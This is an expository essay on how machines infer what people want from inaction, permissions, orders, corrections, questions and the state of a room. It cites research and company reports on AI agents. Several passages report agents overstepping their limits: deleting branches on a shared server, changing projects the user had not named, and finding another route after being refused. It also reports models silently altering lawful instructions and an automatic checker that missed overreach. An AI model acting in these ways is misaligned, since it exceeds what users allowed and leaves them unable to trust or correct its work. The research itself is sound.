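In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed the default in its pension plan. New employees used to have to sign up. From April 1998 the company enrolled them automatically, at 3 per cent of their pay, unless they opted out. Among employees hired after the change, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before it.

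If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures divide the workforce into three parts. About 49 per cent wanted a pension enough to sign up for one, 14 per cent disliked the plan enough to leave it, and the other 37 per cent did whatever required no action. A machine that saw only that an employee had stayed in the plan could not tell whether she would have signed up for it herself. If it inferred that she had chosen to save, it would be wrong 43 per cent of the time, because 37 of every 86 employees who stayed would have stayed out under the old rule.

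Most automatically enrolled participants also kept the 3 per cent rate and the cautious fund that the company had picked, a combination that hardly any earlier participants had chosen. Madrian and Shea suggest that some put off the decision and others took the default as the company's advice. An employee who follows advice has a reason for doing nothing, but her inaction is better evidence of her trust in the company than of how much she wants to save.

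Before a machine treats a person's inaction as permission, it should look for signs that the person noticed, could have objected easily, and has objected to similar things before. It needs the same signs before it takes an unpressed off switch as approval.

### What a permission covers

Giving permission is a response, unlike inaction, but it shows only that a person preferred allowing something to forbidding it. A woman who lets her neighbour park in her drive, for example, may not want a car there. A machine that mistook permission for desire would do permitted things as often as it could in order to please people.

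A permission usually covers many possible acts, and the person giving it judges them together. Suppose someone lets an AI agent delete files in a folder for her. She expects 95 per cent of the deletions to be worth 1 each, because they save her tidying, and 5 per cent to be worth −10 each. The average deletion is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so she says yes. She would still refuse the harmful 5 per cent if she could identify them in advance. If the agent recognises one of those files, her general permission is no reason to delete it.

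Permission also has conditions and can end. The patient's consent covers one procedure, depends on her condition being what the doctors described, and lapses if she withdraws it. People leave many of these limits unstated when they give permission to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such cases from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent moved to delete versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic tested an automatic checker on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker detected the danger but treated a vague request or an earlier approval as consent.

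Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use such agents for software work and surveyed 115. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and found a different way to continue, and the user could not tell whether the new way was consistent with the refusals. Clicking "deny" doesn't show whether the user means, for example, "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password."

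### When no rule covers an act

An agent will often want to do something that nobody has either allowed or forbidden. People face the same problem when they learn the rules of a new place. Shaun Nichols and colleagues have studied how people solve it, notably in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), by Nichols and Gerald Gaus. Participants learned a few rules and then judged an act that none of the rules mentioned. Those who had learned only prohibitions tended to conclude that the act was allowed, while those who had learned only permissions tended to conclude that it was forbidden.

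Both conclusions are reasonable. Nobody would bother to list what is allowed if everything were allowed. Similarly, I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means from the kind of feedback the trainer does give.

People who set rules for AI agents use both prohibitions and permissions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), some participants told an agent never to open files outside a project, while others told it to send emails only to addresses at one company. Permissions are safer for a machine to extend to new cases. Someone who writes a list of prohibitions includes only the harmful acts she can think of, and an agent may come up with others. The agent should therefore be slower than a new employee to conclude that whatever she left out is allowed.

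### Smartphone prompts and predicted permissions

Researchers got their first large body of data on permissions from smartphones. Early Android phones listed everything an app could access and asked the user to accept the list before installing the app. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17 per cent of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to these lists. In a survey of 308 users, 3 per cent correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

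In a 2015 study, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded apps' requests for access to resources on 36 people's phones for a week, then showed the owners some of these requests. At least 80 per cent of the owners would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked over a third of the requests. Later phones asked for permission the first time an app needed a resource, such as the user's location. In a 2017 study of 131 people, Wijesekera's team found that applying this first answer to all later requests gave the wrong result about 15 per cent of the time, because the circumstances changed. A program that took the circumstances into account, and asked again when it was unsure, was wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

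Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict what people would let an AI agent share, such as a passport number with a travel site. About 200 people each answered 20 questions about imagined situations. For each piece of data, they could choose to share or withhold it, either just once or always. The researchers gave a language model each person's earlier answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The model predicted 85.1 per cent of the remaining answers correctly, and 94.4 per cent of the quarter it was most confident about.

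These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Wu and colleagues scored only "always" and "never" answers, but in more than half of cases people wanted the agent to ask again. Of the scored answers, 69 per cent were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Without a person's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9 per cent. With one to four earlier answers, it scored 77.7 per cent, so it does learn about individuals. But people's answers also contain mistakes, which a program that predicts permissions perfectly will repeat. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time.

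### Approval by habit

AI agents ask for permission far more often than phones do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to run a command or change a file. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. To test whether users were being careless, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own work. Still, the fall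 within a session is hard to explain except by fading attention.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 said they click "Always Allow" simply to make requests go away. People may therefore give the broadest permission with the least thought. Even an attentive user may not know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that requests show a command but not its effects, so approving a routine-looking set-up script allows whatever code it contains.

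The testers' figures allow an estimate of how much evidence an approval provides. Suppose one request in ten is for something the user would not want, and she mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of harmless requests. Early in a session, her approval lowers the probability that the action is unwanted from 10 to 8.5 per cent, but after 50 requests it lowers the probability only to 9.6 per cent. Her refusals remain much more informative, raising the probability to 65 per cent early on and to 36 per cent later. A machine that learns from a user's record should therefore give a few refusals far more weight than hundreds of approvals.

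Long-term data are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and their requests for changes halved. But they also took longer over each review, perhaps because of a backlog, so the higher approval rate may not mean they were paying less attention. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users' interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of the agent's turns.

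Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, the main evidence about what they want is now the actions they don't stop, as with the supervisor of the small car. This evidence is weaker when the user isn't watching. The supervisor was watching the road, but 40 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. Interruptions are ambiguous too, because users interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's data, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing information or a correction, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because the user already had enough help.

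### When a request is worth the interruption

As in the off-switch game, consulting a person is worth less when she is less reliable. Suppose an action would save a user 5 minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying work that would take her 1,000 minutes to redo. Asking takes 1 minute of her time. The expected savings, in minutes, are:

| Cost of a mistake | Act at once | Do nothing | Ask, and she catches every mistake | Ask, and she catches 5% |
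|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | −5.05 | 0 | 3.95 | −5.55 |
| 50 minutes, with a backup | 4.45 | 0 | 3.95 | 3.48 |

Without a backup, the machine should ask before acting if the user is attentive. If she approves almost everything, asking is worse than acting at once, because it takes a minute of her time and gives her almost no protection. The machine should then either not take the action or find a safer way to do the task. In this example, asking is better than doing nothing only if she catches at least 60 per cent of mistakes. With a backup, the machine should act without asking, even if the user is attentive. The table leaves out the effect of unnecessary requests, each of which makes her less likely to read the next one.

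Asking people less often, and about larger decisions, might keep their attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, but they are clearly not approving plans by reflex. A plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't.

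Letting people write rules in advance has worked less well so far. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action did. In most of the rules, participants only told the agent to ask them, and when it asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions.

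## Commands, requests and guidance

When someone tells a machine what to do, it can execute the order or treat it as evidence of what the person wants. A nurse faces the same choice when a patient tells her to stop the drip. She can stop it, or she can consider why the patient said so. If the needle has slipped and hurts, moving it would probably suit the patient better than going without the drug. Requests leave even more room for interpretation, since "I'd like to be home by Christmas" names a result but not how to reach it.

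### When disobeying an order helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to estimate θ and then takes the action its estimate favours. In each round of the model, a person orders one of several actions. She chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, so she mostly orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers measure how often the second machine obeys and its "autonomy advantage", which is how much more reward it earns than it would have by always obeying.

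Suppose a woman has taken the morning train so often that her machine assigns a 95 per cent probability to that train being the better one for her today. She names the wrong train one time in ten. When she asks for the evening train, Bayes' rule lowers the probability for the morning train to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68 per cent. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the machine books the morning train against her order. If the probability had started at 80 per cent, it would have fallen to about 31 per cent, and the machine would have booked the evening train as she asked.

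Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with a correct model of a person does at least as well on average by inferring her preferences from her orders and acting on them as it does by simply obeying, and that it does better if she ever errs. With enough evidence, it obeys exactly the orders that are right. The more she errs, the more the machine can gain in the long run, but the more slowly it learns from her.

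Now suppose the woman wants the evening train because her sister will be on it. The machine's model includes prices and times but not who else is on the train, so it still puts the chance of a slip at 0.68 and books the wrong train. In simulations, a machine that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the machine more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Giving more orders does not make up for a missing feature. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a machine with an incomplete model goes on making wrong choices indefinitely.

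Milli and colleagues also found a way for the machine to detect missing features, using a simpler estimate: the θ that makes the person's orders most probable, with no prior. A machine that uses this estimate takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, and it obeys her first order if any θ could make that order the best one. So the machine obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks for each whether a θ fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. If its features are adequate, the fitted θ should nearly always have done so. If it often would not have, the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

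### The case for literal obedience

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve. The paper's own model leaves out several harms of disobedience. For instance, the simulated person never reacts to being overruled. If a machine booked a real passenger on the morning train when she had ordered the evening one, she would have to check every later booking, which might be more trouble for her than her own occasional mistakes. If the machine corrected her mistakes without telling her, she would never learn that she had made them.

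An order can also be a decision that the person giving it has the right to make. A friend may correctly predict that a traveler will regret taking the evening train, but that doesn't entitle the friend to change her ticket. The autonomy advantage measures only how good the outcome is, so it doesn't account for who chose it.

Do What I Mean, a system Warren Teitelman described in 1970, guessed what a programmer had meant by a faulty command. In a story from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a user typed a command to delete his backup files. He had none, so the system interpreted this as a command to delete all his files and started deleting them. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

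These are good reasons to obey an order about a particular train or file, but they are weaker when the order has to be applied to situations its author never thought about.

### A written objective as evidence

A reward function is a command that applies to every situation the machine meets, but its designer has usually tested it on only a few. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in those few situations only.

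In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, tries it on maps of dirt and grass, and likes the result. Later the robot encounters lava. Alice set no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes her function literally drives straight through it.

The robot should instead consider how likely Alice would have been to write this function if her real reward parameter were θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a function the better it works, by her own standards, on the maps she has in mind:

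P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · E[r_θ(ξ) | w, M]),

where w is the written function, M is the set of training maps, and ξ is the route that a robot following w would take on them.

Suppose Alice could write one of two functions, "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". On her map, a robot that avoids grass walks two extra steps, and one that ignores it crosses four squares of grass. Each extra step has a penalty of 1. If each square of grass also has a penalty of 1, the first function loses 2 and the second loses 4, so with β = 1 Alice writes "avoid grass" with probability 0.88. If grass has no penalty, she writes it with probability 0.12. Seeing "avoid grass" therefore raises the robot's belief that she minds grass from 0.5 to 0.88. The map has no lava, so Alice is equally likely to write "avoid grass" whether lava is harmless or fatal, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

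A robot that is unsure about lava may still cross it. As with the two treatments, a robot that can learn nothing more acts on the average reward it expects, so if it gives equal odds to lava being good or bad, it will cross whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add caution as a separate assumption. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and judges each square by the lowest reward any of them assigns to it.

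They tested this on simulated maps in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. It did about as well in a harder version, where it saw only 50 raw measurements of each square and its written reward function came from a formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and the target. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types. The robot then had to find a weighting of its raw measurements that matched routes planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that weighting.

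The method also kept the robot from exploiting one kind of loophole. Two sensors classified the ground identically on every training map, but outside training one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. Alice's function would have worked equally well in training with either sensor, so the robot did not rely on either alone and went to the target that both identified.

The experiments involved no real designer, and the model treats a designer's errors as random, whereas people who write objectives probably tend to forget the same sorts of thing. The robot also has to know which maps Alice had in mind. And a robot that avoids whatever is new will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will use the uncertainty better than avoiding everything unfamiliar. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops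 that idea by having the machine ask the designer to choose between candidate reward functions, picking the candidates it would learn most from comparing.

### What else the speaker could have said

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer of a reward function to a speaker. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, describes this kind of inference mathematically.

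Suppose a machine is carrying a picnic along a beach and its owner calls out, "Do not go into the water." Walking on along the sand would comply, but so would standing still. The machine gives each an equal prior probability of being what she wants, and the only other thing she might have said is "Stand still." The model then has three steps:

1. An imaginary literal listener takes each sentence at face value. After "Stand still", this listener is certain that she wants it to stand still. After "Do not go into the water", the two possibilities remain at one half each.
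2. The speaker chooses a sentence in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to get her meaning. If she wants the machine to stand still, the two sentences score 1 and ½, so she says "Do not go into the water" only one time in three. If she wants it to walk on, "Stand still" scores 0, so she always says "Do not go into the water".
3. The machine applies Bayes' rule to that speaker. The probability that she wants it to walk on is 1 / (1 + ⅓), or 0.75.

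The speaker in the second step follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and her reward is the logarithm of the literal listener's probability. With β = 4 she chooses her words more carefully, and the machine's probability that it should walk on rises to 0.94. The pragmatic machine in the block-building game reasoned about moves in the same way.

The answer depends on what else she could have said, so the problem with choice sets arises again. If she shouts the first words that come to her as the machine rolls towards the waves, she has not chosen them over "Stand still", and the probability returns to one half. The calculation also doesn't show why she wants the machine dry, which will matter when the tide comes in.

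A person's actions can clarify an ambiguous request. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system called CLIPS on this principle in 2024. In one of its two test settings, players need coloured keys to open doors and reach gems. Suppose a player says "Can you pass me that key?" when she could mean either a red key or a blue one. If her path so far is four times as likely for someone heading to the red door as for someone heading to the blue door, the machine's probability that she wants the red key rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

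For each goal the player might have, CLIPS works out a joint plan for her and the machine. It calculates the probability of her moves under that plan, and a language model estimates the probability of her words as a request for the machine's part of it. CLIPS multiplies both by the goal's prior probability to get its posterior probability. The machine then takes the action with the highest expected value over all the goals, so it can fetch a key that several goals require while her goal is still uncertain.

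CLIPS identified goals more accurately and helped more than GPT-4V. It also beat a system that followed instructions literally, and its judgements were close to those of human raters. GPT-4V is a 2023 model, and current models would probably do better. CLIPS also had a complete list of possible goals and a planner that knew the rules of the game, and few people who ask for help at home could supply either.

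### Corrections and edits

People also guide a machine by adjusting what it is already doing. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a mug over her laptop may push the arm aside. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to the planned path, and she has to keep pushing. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) treated the push as evidence about θ instead. Their robot bends its planned path through the point to which the person moved the arm, compares the new path with the old one, and changes the weights in its reward function:

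θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)).

Φ lists the features of a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose a push raises the arm's average distance to the laptop from 10 to 30 centimetres and lowers its average height above the table from 40 to 35. With α = 0.1, the weight for distance rises by 2 and the weight for height falls by 0.5. The robot then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights. In a study, people spent less time and effort correcting an arm that learned this way than one that yielded to pushes without learning from them.

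The woman with the laptop probably did not mean to lower the arm. It is hard to push a heavy arm so that only one feature changes. The following year the team let each push change only the weight of the feature the person seemed to be correcting. People taught the robot better with this version, especially when several features needed changing. A person may also push because of something the robot has no feature for, such as a smell of burning from the motor. In a 2018 method by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, the robot checks how well its features explain a push and learns less when they explain it badly. Like Milli and colleagues' check on the first ten orders, this limits the harm from missing features without identifying them.

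Editing a draft is a similar kind of correction. An edit shows where the draft went wrong and what the writer would rather have, so it gives more information than a low rating. Ge Gao and colleagues (2024) used edits to learn people's writing preferences. When a user changes a draft, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes and stores it with the document. Before the next draft, the system looks up the descriptions stored with the most similar documents. Compared with a system that learned nothing, it reduced editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, with fixed preferences for each type of document. Real writers are less consistent and don't edit everything they dislike.

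When a writer edits a machine's draft, the sentences she leaves alone are weaker evidence of her preferences than the ones she changes. Like a supervisor watching a robot, she intervenes only when the improvement is worth the effort. A machine that treated the unedited sentences as examples of her style would learn to reproduce its own habits.

### Asking instead of guessing

When an instruction leaves out something important, the machine can ask about it. Good questions helped both the trained image model and the assistant with an explicit list of meanings. Most language-model agents have no such training, and in 2025 several teams tested whether they ask when they should.

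Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues took descriptions of real software faults, removed details that a programmer would need, and gave the vague versions to coding agents. A simulated user knew the full description and could answer questions. Agents performed up to 74 per cent better when they questioned the user than when they worked from the vague description alone. But they rarely asked unless their instructions encouraged it, and they were poor at telling vague descriptions from complete ones.

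Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how models handle incomplete instructions by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal one piece per message. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six kinds of task and 15 models. It fell by only about 5 per cent when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause. The models often tried to give a full answer before they had all the details, then kept relying on the wrong guesses they had made.

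Part of the reason may be how developers train chatbots. Raters compare replies to a vague request, where one reply answers it and another asks a question. If the answer happens to guess what the rater meant, it looks better than the question, so the training rewards guessing. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi instead had raters judge a question by the answer it led to in the next turn. Models trained on these judgements gave answers that matched what different users had meant about 5 per cent better than models trained on ordinary ratings.

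Knowing that something is missing is also easier than knowing what to ask. In QuestBench, a 2025 test by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but picked the right question only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. Some could solve the complete version of a problem but couldn't identify the fact missing from the incomplete one.

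These studies used simulated users and models that are now one or two generations old. Figures Anthropic published in 2026 on how people use Claude Code suggest that agents have begun to ask more questions. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Over a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and about an eighth were to clarify a vague request. The figures do not show how often it should have asked but didn't.

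### What developers tell their models

Companies that make language models publish rules for how the models should treat instructions. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 revision, explains that models need to understand people's intentions because they increasingly face situations that their instructions do not address.

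OpenAI's revised Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first but limits what a model may do with its guesses about that intent. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help sending an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

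Under this rule, the machine may use its beliefs about θ to fill gaps in an order, to warn and to ask, but not to replace the order. The machine that was 68 per cent sure about the morning train would remind the woman that she usually takes it, then book the evening train if she confirmed. If she considers the reminder, she gets most of the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience, and the gap in the machine's model does not harm her sister.

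The Spec applies similar limits to evidence from outside the instruction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. They should answer from a particular political or personal perspective if she asks for one, but should not assume she wants one because they think she would like to hear it. Mowshowitz adds that history should not override the details of a request. He approves of much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which makes them little help in hard cases.

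When instructions conflict, a chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, the company would in effect be deciding moral questions for all their users. This differs from Russell's first principle, which makes human preferences the machine's only objective. OpenAI objects less to that objective than to letting a machine act on its own estimate of it.

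*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude, Anthropic's model, should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the goal behind a request and the standards a person would take for granted. For example, someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask. Anthropic also ranks the parties whose instructions count, which it calls principals: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the users.

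The two companies differ more over refusal. Claude has more room to decline a task on ethical grounds, as a conscientious objector, but it has to do so openly. Passing off a deliberately weakened result as its best work counts as dishonesty. So both sets of rules would allow a model to warn the user about the angry email but forbid it to quietly soften the wording and present the result as what the user asked for.

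Models do not always follow these rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how models should behave, and found gaps in consistency of up to 20 per cent.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent, and the highest was Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8 per cent. The two Claude models made silent changes most often in legal work, at 70.8 per cent.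 When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells competing models to businesses, so other researchers should repeat the test. Some of the changes may have been improvements that a careful lawyer would suggest, but a lawyer would point them out, and the client could turn them down.

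## Artefacts and the state of the surroundings

People rarely give orders about things that are already as they want them. Someone who sends a robot to the door doesn't think to add that it should leave the vase standing. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed that the robot could fill such gaps by looking around, because people have already partly arranged the room to suit themselves. If a vase in a busy room is intact, somebody has probably been careful with it.

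### Inferring a past that nobody saw

In the earlier example of the woman and the rug, with β = 1, she walked round the rug 95 per cent of the time if it mattered to her and 12 per cent of the time if it didn't. In this version, the machine sees only that the rug is clean, not which way she walked, and it knows that a crossing leaves a mark one time in ten.

A single walk could have left the rug clean in two ways: she went round it, or she crossed without leaving a mark. The machine adds up their probabilities:

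- if the rug matters to her, 0.953 + 0.047 × 0.9 = 0.995;
- if it doesn't, 0.119 + 0.881 × 0.9 = 0.912.

If a person has made the trip once, the rug is almost as likely to be clean if it doesn't matter to her as if it does, so seeing it clean raises the machine's belief that it matters only from 0.50 to 0.52. If she has made the trip thirty times, the rug would still be clean with probability 0.87 if it matters to her and 0.06 if it doesn't, so seeing it clean raises the belief to 0.93.

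In general, the probability of the present state s₀ for a given θ is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every past τ that ends in s₀. The probability of each past depends on where it started, how likely the person was to take each action, and how likely each action was to have the result it did. The machine therefore has to know how the world works as well as how people choose. If crossings never left marks, a clean rug would be no evidence at all.

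Shah and colleagues' algorithm searches for the reward weights θ that make the present state most probable, taking the prior into account. For each possible past, it calculates how maximum-entropy IRL would adjust θ if that past had been observed. It then averages these adjustments, giving more weight to the pasts that best explain the present state.

### Vases, trains and apples

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where a simulated person, Alice, had acted before the robot arrived. The robot received an order that usually left out something she cared about. They compared the algorithm with a robot that only followed the order and with two cautious robots. One avoided any change to the room's features, and the other avoided making any situation harder to reach later.

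| Test | Order only | Avoids change | Keeps options open | Infers from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fragile toy train on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no order | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the order mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
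| Train needs a battery, and the order omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided change immediately broke the moving train, because a broken train stays where it is. Both cautious robots treated using up a battery as damage. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences noticed that one battery was gone and the train was still running, so it supplied the next battery. It also wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because a wish to get rid of them would explain the missing battery almost as well as a wish to keep the train running.

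In the last test, Alice's shortest route went nowhere near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence of whether she cared about it. The robot broke the vase. When the researchers no longer told the robot where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which the vase had been in her way, and avoided it. The robot got the right answer by considering some pasts that had not happened, which is a weak basis for relying on the method.

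The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if the assumed time is too short. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence of care, but it may miss what she wants done. Two apples in the basket after a few steps suggest that she wants apples, while two after a hundred steps suggest that she hardly cares about them. A robot can therefore infer what to leave alone from its surroundings more reliably than what to do.

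Even the prohibitions a robot infers from the state of a room can forbid too much, because the inferred reward tends to favour keeping the room as it is, whereas most orders require some change. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward for the order, using a hand-tuned weight, and suggested that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

### Running time backwards

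Outside a tiny grid, there are far too many possible pasts to list. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample some of them instead. They train neural networks to guess what the person did just before the present state and what the world was like before that. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Run backwards from the present state and count the features of the resulting pasts.
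2. Start where those pasts begin, run forwards with a simulated person who has the preferences guessed so far, and count the features again.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower the weights of those that are more common in the forward runs.

Suppose the vase is intact but the program's current estimate is that the person likes breaking vases. The backward runs contain an intact vase because they have to lead to the present. In the forward runs, she smashes it. The program therefore lowers the reward for broken vases, and it stops adjusting the reward when the two sets of runs agree.

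The main experiments used simulated bodies rather than rooms. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to make the cheetah balance that way, though it sometimes fell over. The snapshot included the speed of every joint, which a photograph would not show.

Lindner and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that ignores the past and rewards the machine for staying close to the observed state. On the task of running backwards, with one snapshot, the simple rule scored 12,443 and the full method 5,730, compared with 13,361 for a program trained on the true reward. However, the simple rule failed at balancing on one leg, and on a pole-balancing task it scored 6 out of 1,000 while the full method scored 303. Reconstructing the past therefore helped with some tasks but was wasted effort when the goal was already clear from the snapshot. The networks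 used to reconstruct the past were also hard to train. Their errors built up so quickly that, in the balancing experiment, the program looked back no more than ten steps, whereas the state of a home reflects years of activity.

### Where the next jar goes

Research on tidying robots addresses a narrower problem that doesn't require reconstructing the past. *ConSOR* (2023) gives a robot a partly filled pantry and some loose items. The robot must infer the owner's scheme, such as sorting by meal, and use it to put the items away.

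*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) compared seven methods of choosing where to put objects, using arrangements made by 72 people. Each person had arranged six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or display shelf. ConSOR, which uses only what is already on the shelves, chose the same place as the person for 37 per cent of objects when trained on similar furniture. The best method used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to combine the current contents with the person's earlier arrangements, and it chose the same place for 59 per cent.

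Matching the person's exact choice is a strict test, because people often put the same jar on different shelves and don't mind which. The 108 raters who compared four of the methods tolerated most differences in placement. But a single stray object, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could cause the best method to infer a rule from an accident.

A deliberate placement can also be hard to interpret. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) distinguishes placements based on practicality, habit, the grouping of related things and common sense about where things belong. A kettle may stand by the sink because the tap is there or because its owner has always kept it there. A robot helping the owner move house would need to know the reason to decide where the kettle should go in the new kitchen.

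### What people infer from crumbs

People make inferences like these without being taught the mathematics. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people 23 plans of a room with up to three doors and three possible goals. In each plan, an unseen visitor had dropped one pile of biscuit crumbs. Participants rated how likely the visitor was to have used each door and to have been heading for each goal.

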